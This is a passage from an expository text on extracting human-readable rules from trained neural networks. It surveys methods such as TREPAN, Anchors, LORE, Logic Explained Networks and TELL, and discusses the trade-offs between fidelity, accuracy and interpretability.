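Programs that learn decision trees run short of data as the tree grows, because each test divides the examples. If 1,000 loan records split evenly at every test, about 62 are left on each branch after four tests, and the program must use only those to choose the fifth. If the program is copying a network, it can make up more applicants and get the network's output for each. Craven and Shavlik built TREPAN on this idea in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996).

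TREPAN first replaces the true answers in the training data with the network's outputs, then grows the tree one test at a time. To choose each test, it takes the training examples that reach that point in the tree and adds made-up inputs that satisfy the tests above it until it has at least 1,000 cases. It picks the single condition that best separates the network's outputs, then tries to improve it by adding conditions one by one to form an M-of-N test. One such test is enough for the whole loan network.

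The tree grows *best-first*, which means that the next test goes wherever it could raise fidelity most. For each unfinished branch n, TREPAN computes

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already matches the network. A branch that receives 40 per cent of cases and matches the network on 95 per cent of them scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. A branch that receives only 10 per cent but matches on 70 per cent scores 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so TREPAN extends it first. A branch is finished when the program is confident that at least 95 per cent of the cases there get the same output. The whole tree stops at a size that the user chooses, which was 15 tests in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. Since the most promising tests come first, stopping early should cost relatively little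 fidelity.

TREPAN draws each value of a made-up input separately, according to how often it occurs in the training data, so the combinations may be unrealistic even when each value is realistic. For example, it could generate a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the tree would then use some of its 15 tests on applicants who cannot exist.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that builds trees directly from the true answers. All figures except the tree sizes are for cases that were not used to train the network or build the trees.

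| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| US Congress votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

Learning from the network produced a more accurate tree than learning from the data on every task, although the difference on promoters was too small to rule out chance. The size comparison somewhat favors TREPAN, because one M-of-N test can contain many conditions. TREPAN's trees had far fewer conditions than C4.5's for protein-coding DNA (36 against 155), but slightly or clearly more for the other three tasks. Craven and Shavlik considered comprehensibility hard to measure, so they used these counts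 as a stand-in and concluded that the two kinds of tree were equally comprehensible.

In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, a thesis from the same year, Craven also applied TREPAN to groups of networks that vote, a network that forecast exchange rates and one that controlled lifts. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) again found that trees extracted from networks could be more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. A later version of TREPAN favours tests on general concepts taken from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the subject.

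### Evolving a rule set

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) replaces tree growing with artificial evolution. The program keeps a population of 100 rule sets. Over 200 generations, it combines them, alters them at random, and retains those that best match the network. Each rule joins its conditions with "and". A condition compares one input, possibly multiplied by a number or raised to a power, with a threshold or another input. If several rules apply to a case, each adds a weight to its output, and the output with the highest total is chosen. A default rule covers cases where no other rule applies. Lu, Setiono and Liu used the name NeuroRule in the 1990s for a different method, which prunes a network's connections and reads rules from the activations of the remaining hidden units.

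In the first experiment, the only objective was to match the network's output on as many cases as possible. Evolving rules for fit alone tends to produce large rule sets, so a second experiment added the objective of minimizing the total number of conditions. Usually no single rule set is best on both objectives, so the program keeps every rule set that no other beats on both. Kodavanti and colleagues then picked the most accurate of these. A third experiment returned to the single objective but withheld the original data. Instead, the program generated random patients within the observed range of each measurement and used the network's outputs for them.

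The networks had hidden layers of 32 and 16 units and learned to recognise breast cancer, heart disease or diabetes from patient data. Kodavanti and colleagues trained them only on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle 80, 90 or 95 per cent of the distribution, and kept patients with extreme values for a separate test. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs for the 90 per cent setting.

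| Task and patients | Network | Rules: fit only | Rules: fit and brevity | Rules: no original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, typical | 97.9% | 93.8% | 96.1% | 88.3% |
| Breast cancer, extreme | 88.7% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 90.8% |
| Heart disease, typical | 88.0% | 87.6% | 86.8% | 83.3% |
| Heart disease, extreme | 74.4% | 84.4% | 83.1% | 82.8% |
| Diabetes, typical | 72.6% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
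| Diabetes, extreme | 69.7% | 70.6% | 70.7% | 69.6% |

The second objective made the rule sets much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. In this setting, the average number of conditions fell from 73 to 1.9 for breast cancer, from 75 to 6.5 for heart disease, and from 101 to 13.9 for diabetes. Across all settings, the average ranged from 39 to 197 without the second objective and from 1.5 to 13.9 with it. The short rule sets were also more accurate than the network on extreme patients in seven of nine comparisons. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that a short rule set cannot fit the noise in the training data and has to rely on general patterns, which still hold for unusual patients.

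They also ran EVOTER, an earlier program from the same group that evolves rules from the true answers without any network. When fit was the only objective, the rules learned from the network were more accurate than EVOTER's in 15 of 18 comparisons. When brevity was added as an objective for both programs, they were more accurate in only 8 of 18. For these three diseases, the network is apparently not needed to produce a short and accurate rule set.

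Withholding the original data lowered the rules' accuracy by up to 7.5 percentage points. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute this to the network's unreliable outputs for kinds of patients that were rare or absent in its training data. Rules evolved on random patients copy those outputs too. If this explanation is right, the less accurate rules might describe the network better than the others. The results cannot settle this, because Kodavanti and colleagues evolved the rules to match the network but report only how often the rules matched the true diagnosis.

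### What a fidelity figure hides

Accuracy and fidelity can differ even when both are high. Suppose a network sorts 1,000 cases into two classes and gets 900 right. A set of extracted rules agrees with the network on 880 of those 900 cases and on 70 of the 100 it got wrong.

| | Rules agree with network | Rules disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Network wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
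| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

Fidelity is 95 per cent overall but only 70 per cent on the network's errors. With two classes, the rules must be right whenever they disagree with a wrong network. They are therefore right on 910 cases, made up of 880 where the network is also right and 30 where it is wrong. This gives them an accuracy of 91 per cent, higher than the network's, so they are the better choice for prediction. But if the network wrongly refused a loan, there is a 30 per cent chance that the rules would have approved it, in which case they can't explain the refusal.

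For any task with two classes, the two accuracies and the fidelity are enough to fill in such a table. TREPAN's promoter tree disagreed with its network on 14.3 per cent of cases. The network was 3.0 points more accurate, so only the tree was wrong on 8.65 per cent of all cases, and only the network was wrong on 5.65 per cent. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of cases in total, so the tree reproduced its errors on the remaining 3.75 per cent, or about 40 per cent of the network's errors. The rules that Towell and Shavlik extracted from inside their promoter network reproduced even fewer of its mistakes.

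Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, calls this conflict the fidelity–accuracy dilemma. When the network is wrong about a case, the rules lose accuracy if they copy its answer and fidelity if they correct it. In the example above, changing the rules to match the network on the 30 errors they now correct would raise fidelity to 98 per cent but reduce accuracy to 88 per cent. The other 20 disagreements pose no dilemma, because the network is right about them. Changing the rules to match it on only those cases would raise fidelity to 97 per cent and accuracy to 93 per cent. Rules that match the network on every case have the same accuracy as the network, 90 per cent.

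Researchers had usually graded extracted rules on fidelity, accuracy, comprehensibility and consistency together. Zhou argues that this confuses two projects. The first uses a network to find accurate, readable rules, so fidelity is irrelevant. The second tries to understand the network itself, so accuracy is irrelevant, and rules more accurate than the network are undesirable because they cannot be describing how it works.

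By this standard, the 2026 NeuroRule belongs mostly to the first project, though its stated purpose is to make networks explainable. When trained on the middle 80 per cent of breast cancer patients, the network was right on 75.9 per cent of the extreme patients, and the short rules were right on 92.5 per cent. When the rules and the network agree on a patient, both are right or both are wrong, so they must have disagreed on at least 16.6 per cent of the extreme patients. The rules may be good medical rules, but their fidelity to the network on these patients was at most 83.4 per cent.

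### Rules for a single case

A surrogate for a whole network has to be simple even where the network is complex. *Local* methods explain one output at a time and copy the network only for inputs close to the one that produced that output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule that holds the output in place while everything else about the case varies. Let x be the case, f(x) the network's output, and D a distribution of variations on the case, from which the program draws inputs z. For a rule A whose conditions x meets,

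precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z meets A

coverage(A) = the probability that z meets A.

The rule is an *anchor* if its precision is at least a chosen level, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95 per cent. Among anchors, they prefer the one with the highest coverage.

At one bank, all sixteen kinds of loan applicant may be equally common. The earlier rule "a steady job and no missed payments" then has a precision of only 75 per cent, so it is not an anchor. At another bank, perhaps only 4 per cent of applicants with a steady job and no missed payments have a large debt and no savings. The same rule then has a precision of 96 per cent and is an anchor. Both banks use the same network, so whether a rule is an anchor depends partly on who applies.

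Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the program starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time, and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It estimates precision by running the network on random variations, and it uses most of these runs on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule once the runs establish with statistical confidence that its precision is high enough.

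Anchors can be very short. A network that classified film reviews labelled "This movie is not bad" as positive, and the anchor was the presence of the words "not" and "bad". Another network, which answered questions about a photograph, answered "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the word "What". The network also answered "dog" when asked about the floor. A weighted list of the words in the original question would probably not have shown this.

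Anchors are accurate, but they have narrow coverage. For networks with two hidden layers of 50 units, anchors gave the right output for 93 to 97 per cent of the new cases they applied to. But the average anchor applied to only 7.6 per cent of cases in a task about income, 16.6 per cent in one about loans, and 1.1 per cent in one about re-arrest after prison. For cases close to the boundary between two outputs, an anchor may be little more than a description of the person. One anchor in the income task listed nine of the twelve facts on file.

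Ribeiro and colleagues also tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students predicted a model's outputs on new cases and could answer "I don't know". In the income task, students who had seen one anchor got every prediction they made right and took 13 seconds over each. Those who had instead seen one explanation from LIME, an earlier method that gives each fact a weight, got 68 per cent of their predictions right and took 28 seconds. The anchor group made predictions for 43 per cent of cases, and the LIME group for 89 per cent. The students with an anchor seem to have recognised when the rule did not apply, which is hard to do with a list of weights. After a second explanation, however, the LIME group got slightly more of its predictions right on this task, 90 per cent against 87.

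An anchor doesn't show what would have changed the output. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduces LORE, a method that does. LORE uses an evolutionary algorithm to generate about 1,000 artificial neighbours of the case. All are evolved to be similar to the case, half with the same output and half with the opposite one, so they cluster near the boundary between the two outputs. LORE then fits a small decision tree to the network's outputs for these neighbours. The rule is the path that the case follows through the tree.

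In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 applies for a loan. The rule is that the system refuses clerks aged 25 or under with an income of at most 900. Four other paths in the tree lead to approval. The applicant fails one condition on two of these paths and two conditions on the others. LORE keeps the two paths with only one failed condition, which are the nearest, as *counterfactual rules*. Under these rules, the applicant would get the loan with an income above 900 or with a different kind of job.

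The tree is only a copy of the network, so its path for a case can end in an output that the network did not give. For neural networks, the tree's output for the case being explained matched the network's 98 per cent of the time on a credit task and 99 per cent on one about criminal risk, but only 92 per cent on the income task. In about one income case in twelve, the rule therefore entailed the opposite of the output it was supposed to explain. The counterfactual rules were much less reliable. Guidotti and colleagues altered each case just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule and ran the original system again. Averaged over networks and other kinds of model, the output was the predicted one only 59 per cent of the time, so an applicant who raised their income to 901 because of such a rule might well be refused again.

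### Different rules that fit equally well

Anchors and LORE both rely on random sampling, so running either one twice on the same case can produce two different rules. Guidotti and colleagues ran each method ten times per case and measured overlap by dividing the number of inputs two rules share by the number that appear in either. If two rules each mention three inputs and have two in common, the score is 2/4 = 0.5. For neural networks, LORE averaged between 0.69 and 0.83, depending on the task, and Anchors between 0.53 and 0.79. A refused applicant could therefore ask twice and receive different reasons, although the network had not changed. The score compares only which inputs appear, so it doesn't reflect changes in the thresholds.

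Better sampling would reduce this kind of variation, but some rules disagree for reasons other than chance. Suppose that nobody in a bank's records has a large debt, and that the people with a steady job are exactly the people with savings. The loan network approves all of these people and refuses everyone else on file. The rule "The network approves everyone with a steady job and nobody else" then has a fidelity of 100 per cent, and so does the same rule with "savings" in place of "a steady job". Both rules are false, but as with the earlier rule about savings, checking the same records again would not reveal this. The network refuses an applicant with a job, missed payments and no savings, which disproves the first rule, and approves one with a job, no missed payments and no savings, which disproves the second.

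Made-up cases can expose such rules because they separate values that always occur together in the data. TREPAN's method of drawing each value separately helps here, though it also produces the implausible 19-year-old. Sampling only realistic cases can lead to rules that credit the wrong input, while sampling freely can lead to rules that describe the network's behaviour on cases where nobody will use it.

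The rule sets from *NeuroRule* vary in size as well as content. For diabetes in the 95 per cent setting, the program produced rule sets averaging 197 conditions when it aimed only for fit and 10 when it also aimed for brevity. Their accuracy on typical patients was 72.1 and 71.3 per cent respectively. A reader given a long rule set would conclude that the network uses dozens of combinations of facts, while a reader given a short one would think the network simple. The usual test of *consistency*, as Zhou defines it, would not detect this difference, because it measures whether rules from different training runs classify cases in the same way, which they can do while citing quite different conditions.

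### Rudin's objection

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that surrogates are the wrong tool for decisions about bail, parole or medical treatment. A readable surrogate that matched the network perfectly could simply replace it. A surrogate with 90 per cent fidelity differs from the network in one case in ten, and a person reading an explanation can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

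Rudin thinks a more important problem is that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Models that predict re-arrest mostly use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the American data. The rule "if the defendant is black, the model predicts re-arrest" could therefore match such a model's outputs fairly well, even if race is not among the model's inputs. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts. ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

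Someone who can run the model can check for this error by changing only the defendant's race. Outsiders usually cannot do this with a proprietary system. The check is also impossible when a rule involves something that is not an input, such as a stroke in a handwritten digit. Researchers then have to intervene on the activations inside the network.

The first half of the dilemma applies only to a surrogate that covers every case, and a rule can be exactly right while covering only some. "The network approves anyone with a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt" is true of the loan network without exception, but the network is still needed because the rule gives no output for most applicants. Anchors are meant to be rules of this kind, though with a tolerance of 5 per cent. A perfect copy may also replace the network without explaining it, if the copy is unreadable like the exact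 trees of Nguyen and colleagues. And even a network that is unnecessary once the rules exist may have been needed to find them, as TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 suggests.

Defenders of surrogates mostly accept that an imperfect copy misreports the network, but deny that this makes it useless. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and that people rely on those reasons anyway. They cite an experiment in which approximate explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists working with an AI system identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted parts of the X-ray. Both experiments measured usefulness, and the second tested highlighting, not rules.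 Even if explanations can be useful, that does not help a person who is given a wrong one. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made the joint decisions of people and AI systems worse.

Oh (2024) argues in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* that an approximate rule can give real understanding if people know its limits and test what it suggests, because scientists learn a great deal from simplifications they know to be false, even though Hempel's model of explanation requires true premises. The argument works best when the aim is to learn about the world, for instance when a rule extracted from a medical network suggests a hypothesis about a disease that a laboratory can test. An applicant who wants to know why a network refused a loan has no such independent test. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific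 Models* (2026) argues that even in science, outside evidence has to confirm any hypothesis drawn from a faithful explanation of an accurate model. The explanation identifies what the model relies on, but the phenomenon itself may work differently.

Rudin recommends building a readable model from the start. Rudin finds that on tables of meaningful facts, much simpler models are about as accurate as networks, and cites a model with three rules, based on age and past crimes, that predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* objects that models designed to be interpretable have also turned out to give unfaithful explanations. Its main example is attention, a component of language networks. Many researchers had taken attention weights to show which words mattered. The objection is weak against a three-rule model, because the rules are the whole computation.

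The medical results of Kodavanti and colleagues fit Rudin's position well, since short rules evolved without a network were about as accurate as rules that copied one. Ribeiro and colleagues note that almost no readable rule-based model is suitable for text and images, so there is often no alternative to the network. But a surrogate for such a network also needs readable inputs, and individual pixels are not readable. Whole-network surrogates therefore work best on tables of named facts, where people also need a network least.

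## Can a rule be added from outside or built into the network?

For a network that recognises pictures, someone has to supply readable names, and perhaps the rule as well. Both can come from existing knowledge of the subject, which a second program connects to the network. Such a rule is readable from the start but may have little to do with how the network works. Alternatively, designers can restrict the network's form before training so that its weights translate into a rule, which describes the network itself as long as the restrictions hold.

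### Finding named concepts in the activations

Leite and colleagues describe a method that de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite introduced in 2021. It needs a trained network and an *ontology*, here a set of logical statements that define a subject's terms by means of one another. They tested it on XTRAINS, a collection of train pictures, with an ontology that includes these statements:

- A train is of type B if it is a passenger train or a long freight train.
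- A long freight train is a train that is both long and a freight train.
- A train is long if it has at least two long wagons, or at least three wagons.
- A train is a freight train if it has at least two freight wagons.

The main network takes a picture and outputs only whether the train is of type B. For each concept in the ontology, such as "long train", the researchers train a small *mapping network* that takes activations of the main network and outputs whether the concept applies to the picture. When the main network outputs "type B", a reasoning program searches for detected concepts and statements in the ontology that together entail this output. For one picture, the mapping networks detected that the train is long and is a freight train, and the program used rules from the ontology to derive that it is a long freight train and therefore of type B.

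A few units often hold the information about a concept. The network for type A trains has 10,480 activations in its fully connected layers, and four of them were enough to detect war trains with 99.3 per cent accuracy. Freight trains were harder to detect, and the type B network needed 1,247 activations to reach 94.9 per cent accuracy. Training a mapping network also takes few labelled pictures.

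For the networks that recognise types A, B and C, all the concepts cited in a justification were correct for 85.5, 94.2 and 90.6 per cent of pictures respectively. The program found no justification for 3 per cent of the type B pictures. Such a failure is useful because it means that the main network or a mapping network has made a mistake, or that the ontology has a gap.

### Whose vocabulary?

An ontology can also make rules shorter. Sarker, Xie and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Trained Neural Networks with Semantic Web Technologies*, give the example of two extracted rules that are identical except that one mentions oaks and the other maples. If the ontology lists oaks and maples as trees, one rule about trees can replace both.

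Their program, DL-Learner, receives two groups of cases that a network has classified differently. It searches for descriptions that fit every case in one group and none in the other, with a preference for short ones. The vocabulary came from SUMO, a general ontology with about 25,000 terms. The first test used three pictures of outdoor warehouses and three of indoor ones, each with a list of the objects in it. DL-Learner returned ten descriptions, among them "contains a road", "contains a building" and "contains no ceiling". All ten separate the six pictures perfectly, so the test gives no reason to prefer any of them.

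Another of the ten was "contains a self-connected object", which SUMO defines as an object that doesn't consist of disconnected parts. SUMO's hierarchy places roads under this term. A person would probably say that the shelves in the indoor pictures also fit the definition, and so find the description false. The rules are correct only in the ontology's sense of the words. In a different test, DL-Learner had to include industrial supplies as well as furniture because SUMO does not count a shelf as furniture.

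Sarker and colleagues ran these experiments without a neural network. They used pictures that came with scene labels and object lists, and assumed that a network had assigned the labels. One description of market scenes, "contains a sentient agent", correctly excluded the warehouses only because the object list for one warehouse omitted a man driving a forklift. Sarker and colleagues planned to apply the method to groups of hidden units to find out what the units respond to.

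The digit system by Whitten and colleagues (2021) also relies on a vocabulary, describing each handwritten digit by named properties instead of pixels. People can read such a description immediately, but it can include only properties that someone thought to name.

### Checking an output against laws

Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino (2025), in *Nomological Deductive Reasoning for Trustworthy, Human-Readable, and Actionable AI Outputs*, apply Hempel's model of explanation directly. They wrote fifteen "laws" of lending, such as "an applicant with more than two existing loans is high-risk". Their system works in four steps:

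1. A statistical model predicts whether an applicant is a good or bad credit risk, and the program identifies the most influential inputs.
2. The program turns the applicant's data into logical facts, such as "has no checking account".
3. It applies the laws to these facts and derives whatever follows.
4. If the prediction is among the conclusions, the program puts the laws it used into plain sentences. If not, it issues a warning or asks for more information.

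The test used the German credit dataset, with 700 applicants for training and 300 for testing. The statistical model was a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, although a neural network could be used instead. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino report an accuracy of 97 per cent, and all 300 predictions followed from the laws. The accuracy is surprising because standard methods usually classify about three quarters of these applicants correctly. The paper does not explain the difference.

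The perfect consistency is less impressive than it sounds, because the laws can conflict. One law is that applicants under 25 with long loans are high-risk, while another is that anyone whose loan runs for more than twelve months is not. A 22-year-old who wants a three-year loan meets the conditions of both, so the program can derive either output, and the opposite prediction would have been just as consistent. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino acknowledge that their system cannot yet handle conflicting rules. They plan to test the explanations on users but have not done so yet.

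### Justifying an output and explaining it

Even a consistent set of laws might not be the reason for an output. Suppose the bank's handbook has a rule that the bank refuses anyone with a large debt. An applicant has a large debt, no missed payments, no steady job and no savings. The loan network computes a total of 0 and refuses. The refusal follows from the handbook's rule and the applicant's debt, so the derivation has the form of a deductive explanation. But if the applicant paid off the debt, the total would rise only to 3, and the network would still refuse. The handbook's rule is also false for the network, which approves people with a large debt if they have a job, savings and no missed payments.

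The handbook *justifies* the refusal by showing that the bank's policy supports it. A rule *explains* the refusal only if it describes the network. A justification is enough for a loan officer checking whether the decision complies with policy, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation. A justification alone could mislead the applicant into spending a year paying off the wrong debt.

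Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino's comparison of methods may include an example of this. For one applicant whom the forest classified as a bad risk, their system's explanation was the lack of a checking account. LIME, which estimates each input's influence by testing the model on altered cases, showed the applicant's status as a foreign worker as the strongest negative influence. Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino prefer the first explanation because it refers to a banking norm. If LIME's result was correct, that explanation replaced a troubling reason with a respectable one. LIME is an approximation and its result may be wrong, but it at least depends on how the model behaves.

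If the laws influenced the prediction, they would be part of the reason for it. The paper is unclear about whether they do. Its pseudocode puts the reasoning before the prediction, but in its description of the experiment, the forest predicts first and the laws are applied afterwards.

Mapping networks are less open to the objection because they take the cause from the network's own activations. Leite and colleagues found that they could extract concepts more accurately if the concepts were relevant to the main network's task. This is evidence that the activations contain the concepts, but not that the main network uses them. One could test this by changing the four activations that indicate a war train and seeing whether the output changes. The trains are also an easy case because the ontology defines the three types, whereas no ontology defines which borrowers will repay. A network that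 classifies the trains correctly has to compute something equivalent to the ontology's definitions, at least on these pictures.

In a follow-up, Ferreira, de Sousa Ribeiro, Gonçalves and Leite (2022) learn the rule instead of assuming it. The mapping networks turn each picture into a list of concepts, and a program then searches for statements that link these concepts to the main network's outputs. The resulting surrogate takes named concepts as inputs and had a fidelity of 99.7, 98.7 and 99.3 per cent for the three networks. For type B, the program learned the ontology's definition with a small addition, that a passenger train must not be an empty train.

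The learned rule depends on which concepts people provide. With concepts for whole trains, the program learned that a type A train is a war train or an empty train. With concepts for single wagons, it learned that a type A train

*has a passenger car or no freight wagon, and has a reinforced car or no passenger car.*

The two rules are nearly equivalent. If a train has a passenger car, the second rule requires a reinforced car too, which makes it a war train. If it has no passenger car, the rule also forbids freight wagons, which leaves only empty wagons. Both rules are fully explicit, and the second uses simpler terms, but most people would need pen and paper to work out what the second one describes.

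### Networks that come with a truth table

If the rule and the network are the same thing, the rule cannot misdescribe the network. Logic Explained Networks are designed to achieve this. Their inputs must be named concepts with values between 0 and 1. In a table of patient data, the concepts are facts about the patient. For images, another network has to compute them first. In an example from *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021), one network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a score for each of the ten digits. A Logic Explained Network then uses these scores to determine whether the digit is even.

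After training, a program rounds every input and output to 0 or 1 and lists them in a truth table. It then turns each row with output 1 into a condition and joins the conditions with "or". For example, suppose a network has learned to output 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. The inputs (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3) round to (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the rule is "the second but not the first, or the first but not the second".

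With 90 concepts, each row would have 90 conditions. Training therefore pushes most weights towards zero, and the program keeps only the columns that still matter. The program may also drop rare rows, because they could come from unusual cases.

Ciravegna and colleagues write that such a network's explanations perfectly match its outputs. This would be true if all inputs were exactly 0 or 1, the table contained every combination, and the missing columns and rows made no difference. But the table contains only combinations that occur in the data, and rounding merges cases that the network may treat differently.

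*Transparent Explainable Logic Layers* (Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues, 2024) shows how much of what a network has learned can be lost in rounding. In one experiment, each case had five inputs, all random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct output was 1 if x₁ was above 0.5 and either x₂ was above 0.2 or x₃ was above 0.7. One type of Logic Explained Network was right 99.1 per cent of the time, so it had clearly learned to use all three inputs, but its best rule was "x₁ > 0.5", which omits x₂ and x₃.

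This is the best rule that a cut-off of 0.5 allows, because when x₁ is above 0.5, the output is more likely to be 1 than 0 whichever side of 0.5 each of the other inputs is on. The rule omits two of the three relevant inputs but is still right 93 per cent of the time. It fails only if x₁ is above 0.5, x₂ is at most 0.2 and x₃ is at most 0.7, which happens in 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 7 per cent of cases.

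The available designs restrict the network to different degrees. *Learning Logic Explanations by Neural Networks* (Ciravegna, Giannini and colleagues, 2023) describes the strictest, the ψ network, in which each unit keeps only a few inputs, ideally between two and nine. This makes every unit readable but reduces what the network can learn. The ReLU network keeps all its connections and ignores the less important inputs only when the program writes the rule. The entropy network learns a separate selection of inputs for each class. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) reports that the entropy network is as accurate as a black box.

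Ragno and colleagues compared these designs with their own, TELL, and with a decision tree. They measured fidelity by the F1 score, which is high only if a rule applies to most of the cases that the network assigns to a class and to few others. Their fidelity figures are therefore not directly comparable with fidelity measured as the share of matching outputs. The table gives accuracy first and fidelity second, both in per cent.

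| Task | ψ network | ReLU network | Entropy network | TELL | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival after intensive care | 76.6 / 58.4 | 79.1 / 75.3 | 78.9 / 71.5 | 79.3 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 100 |
| Type of democracy | 91.1 / 60.3 | 92.9 / 85.5 | 90.3 / 87.4 | 92.5 / 97.6 | 84.9 / 100 |
| Even or odd digit | 99.8 / 69.6 | 99.9 / 93.7 | 99.8 / 41.0 | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 100 |
| Bird species | 92.2 / 75.4 | 92.4 / 97.5 | 92.6 / 97.6 | 92.4 / 98.0 | 80.6 / 100 |

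The networks differ little in accuracy but widely in fidelity. The entropy network was almost always right about whether a digit was even, yet its rules had a fidelity of only 41 per cent, even though listing the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 is enough to solve the task. The decision tree has perfect fidelity because its rules are the model, but it was twelve points less accurate on birds.

For images, even a rule with perfect fidelity explains only the last part of the computation. A rule might classify a bird with a yellow head and a black body as a yellow-headed blackbird. It does not explain how the first network identified the head as yellow, and the network's "yellow head" category may not match what a reader understands by the term.

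### Weights that translate into a rule

TELL, short for Transparent Explainable Logic Layer, does without a truth table. It is a layer of units whose weights cannot be negative and whose inputs must be 0 or 1. A unit counts as on if its weighted sum, including the constant, is above zero. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives the example of a unit that is on when

5x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.5 > 0.

The first input is enough by itself. The second and third contribute 2 each, so neither is enough alone, but together they are. The rule is "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", and it matches the unit on all eight combinations of inputs.

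This is the same search that SUBSET performs, but TELL's training creates the conditions under which the search is exact, whereas SUBSET has to assume them. The loan network already qualifies as a TELL unit if "no large debt" replaces "large debt" as an input. TELL can do this for any task by adding the opposite of each input as an extra input.

A unit can still have many exact rules, as in the 252-rule example, and searching for them can take exponential time. To limit this, Ragno and colleagues remove the smallest weights during training and then continue training the rest. This doesn't make the rules less faithful, because they describe the smaller network, which is the one people will use.

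Using TELL as the final layer reduced accuracy moderately in a test with PIP-Net, a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a picture with typical parts it has learned. Accuracy fell from 84.8 per cent to 82.3 per cent, and the rules had a fidelity of 95.2. The most accurate Logic Explained Network in this test matched PIP-Net's accuracy, but its rules had a fidelity of only 75.6.

TELL requires inputs of 0 or 1, but PIP-Net's outputs can take other values. TELL therefore learns a cut-off for each input and converts values above it to numbers near 1 and values below it to numbers near 0. The conversion is never perfect. Suppose x₁ is 0 in the example above, and both x₂ and x₃ come out as 0.6. Both count as true, so the rule applies, but the weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.6 − 2.5 = −0.1, and the unit stays off. A penalty during training discourages such in-between values. When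 Ragno and colleagues left out this penalty in their artificial task, fidelity fell from 97.8 to 95.1 per cent.

When there are several classes, each has its own unit and rule, and the network selects the class with the highest output. A picture may satisfy the rules for two species, or for none, and the network will still select one. Ragno and colleagues report 100 per cent fidelity for each unit considered separately. The rules explain why a picture counts as a blackbird, but not always why the network selected "blackbird" over another species whose rule the picture also satisfied.

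Later work extends TELL to networks that process graphs, such as molecules described by their atoms and bonds. In *Faithful Explanations for Graph Classification Using Logic*, Ragno uses the TELL layer to approximate the decisions of an existing graph network, so the layer is again a surrogate. Ragno's *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) also presents a graph network that derives rules for its own decisions.

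### Łukasiewicz networks

TELL has trouble with values between 0 and 1 because ordinary logic has no place for them. The logic of the Polish philosopher Jan Łukasiewicz does. It treats them as degrees of truth and defines "not", "and" and "or" by simple arithmetic:

not a = 1 − a

a and b = a + b − 1, or 0 if that is negative

a or b = a + b, or 1 if that is greater.

If a and b are both 0 or 1, these definitions give the usual answers. If both are 0.5, "a and b" is 0.

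A unit can do exactly this arithmetic if it replaces negative totals with 0 and totals above 1 with 1, and if every weight is −1, 0 or 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a constant of −1 makes the unit compute "and", and a constant of 0 makes it compute "or". In general, if p weights are 1 and n weights are −1, the unit computes "and" if its constant is 1 − p and "or" if its constant is n. An input with weight −1 appears in the formula with "not" in front of it. If every unit meets these conditions, the network computes a logical formula exactly, even for inputs between 0 and 1.

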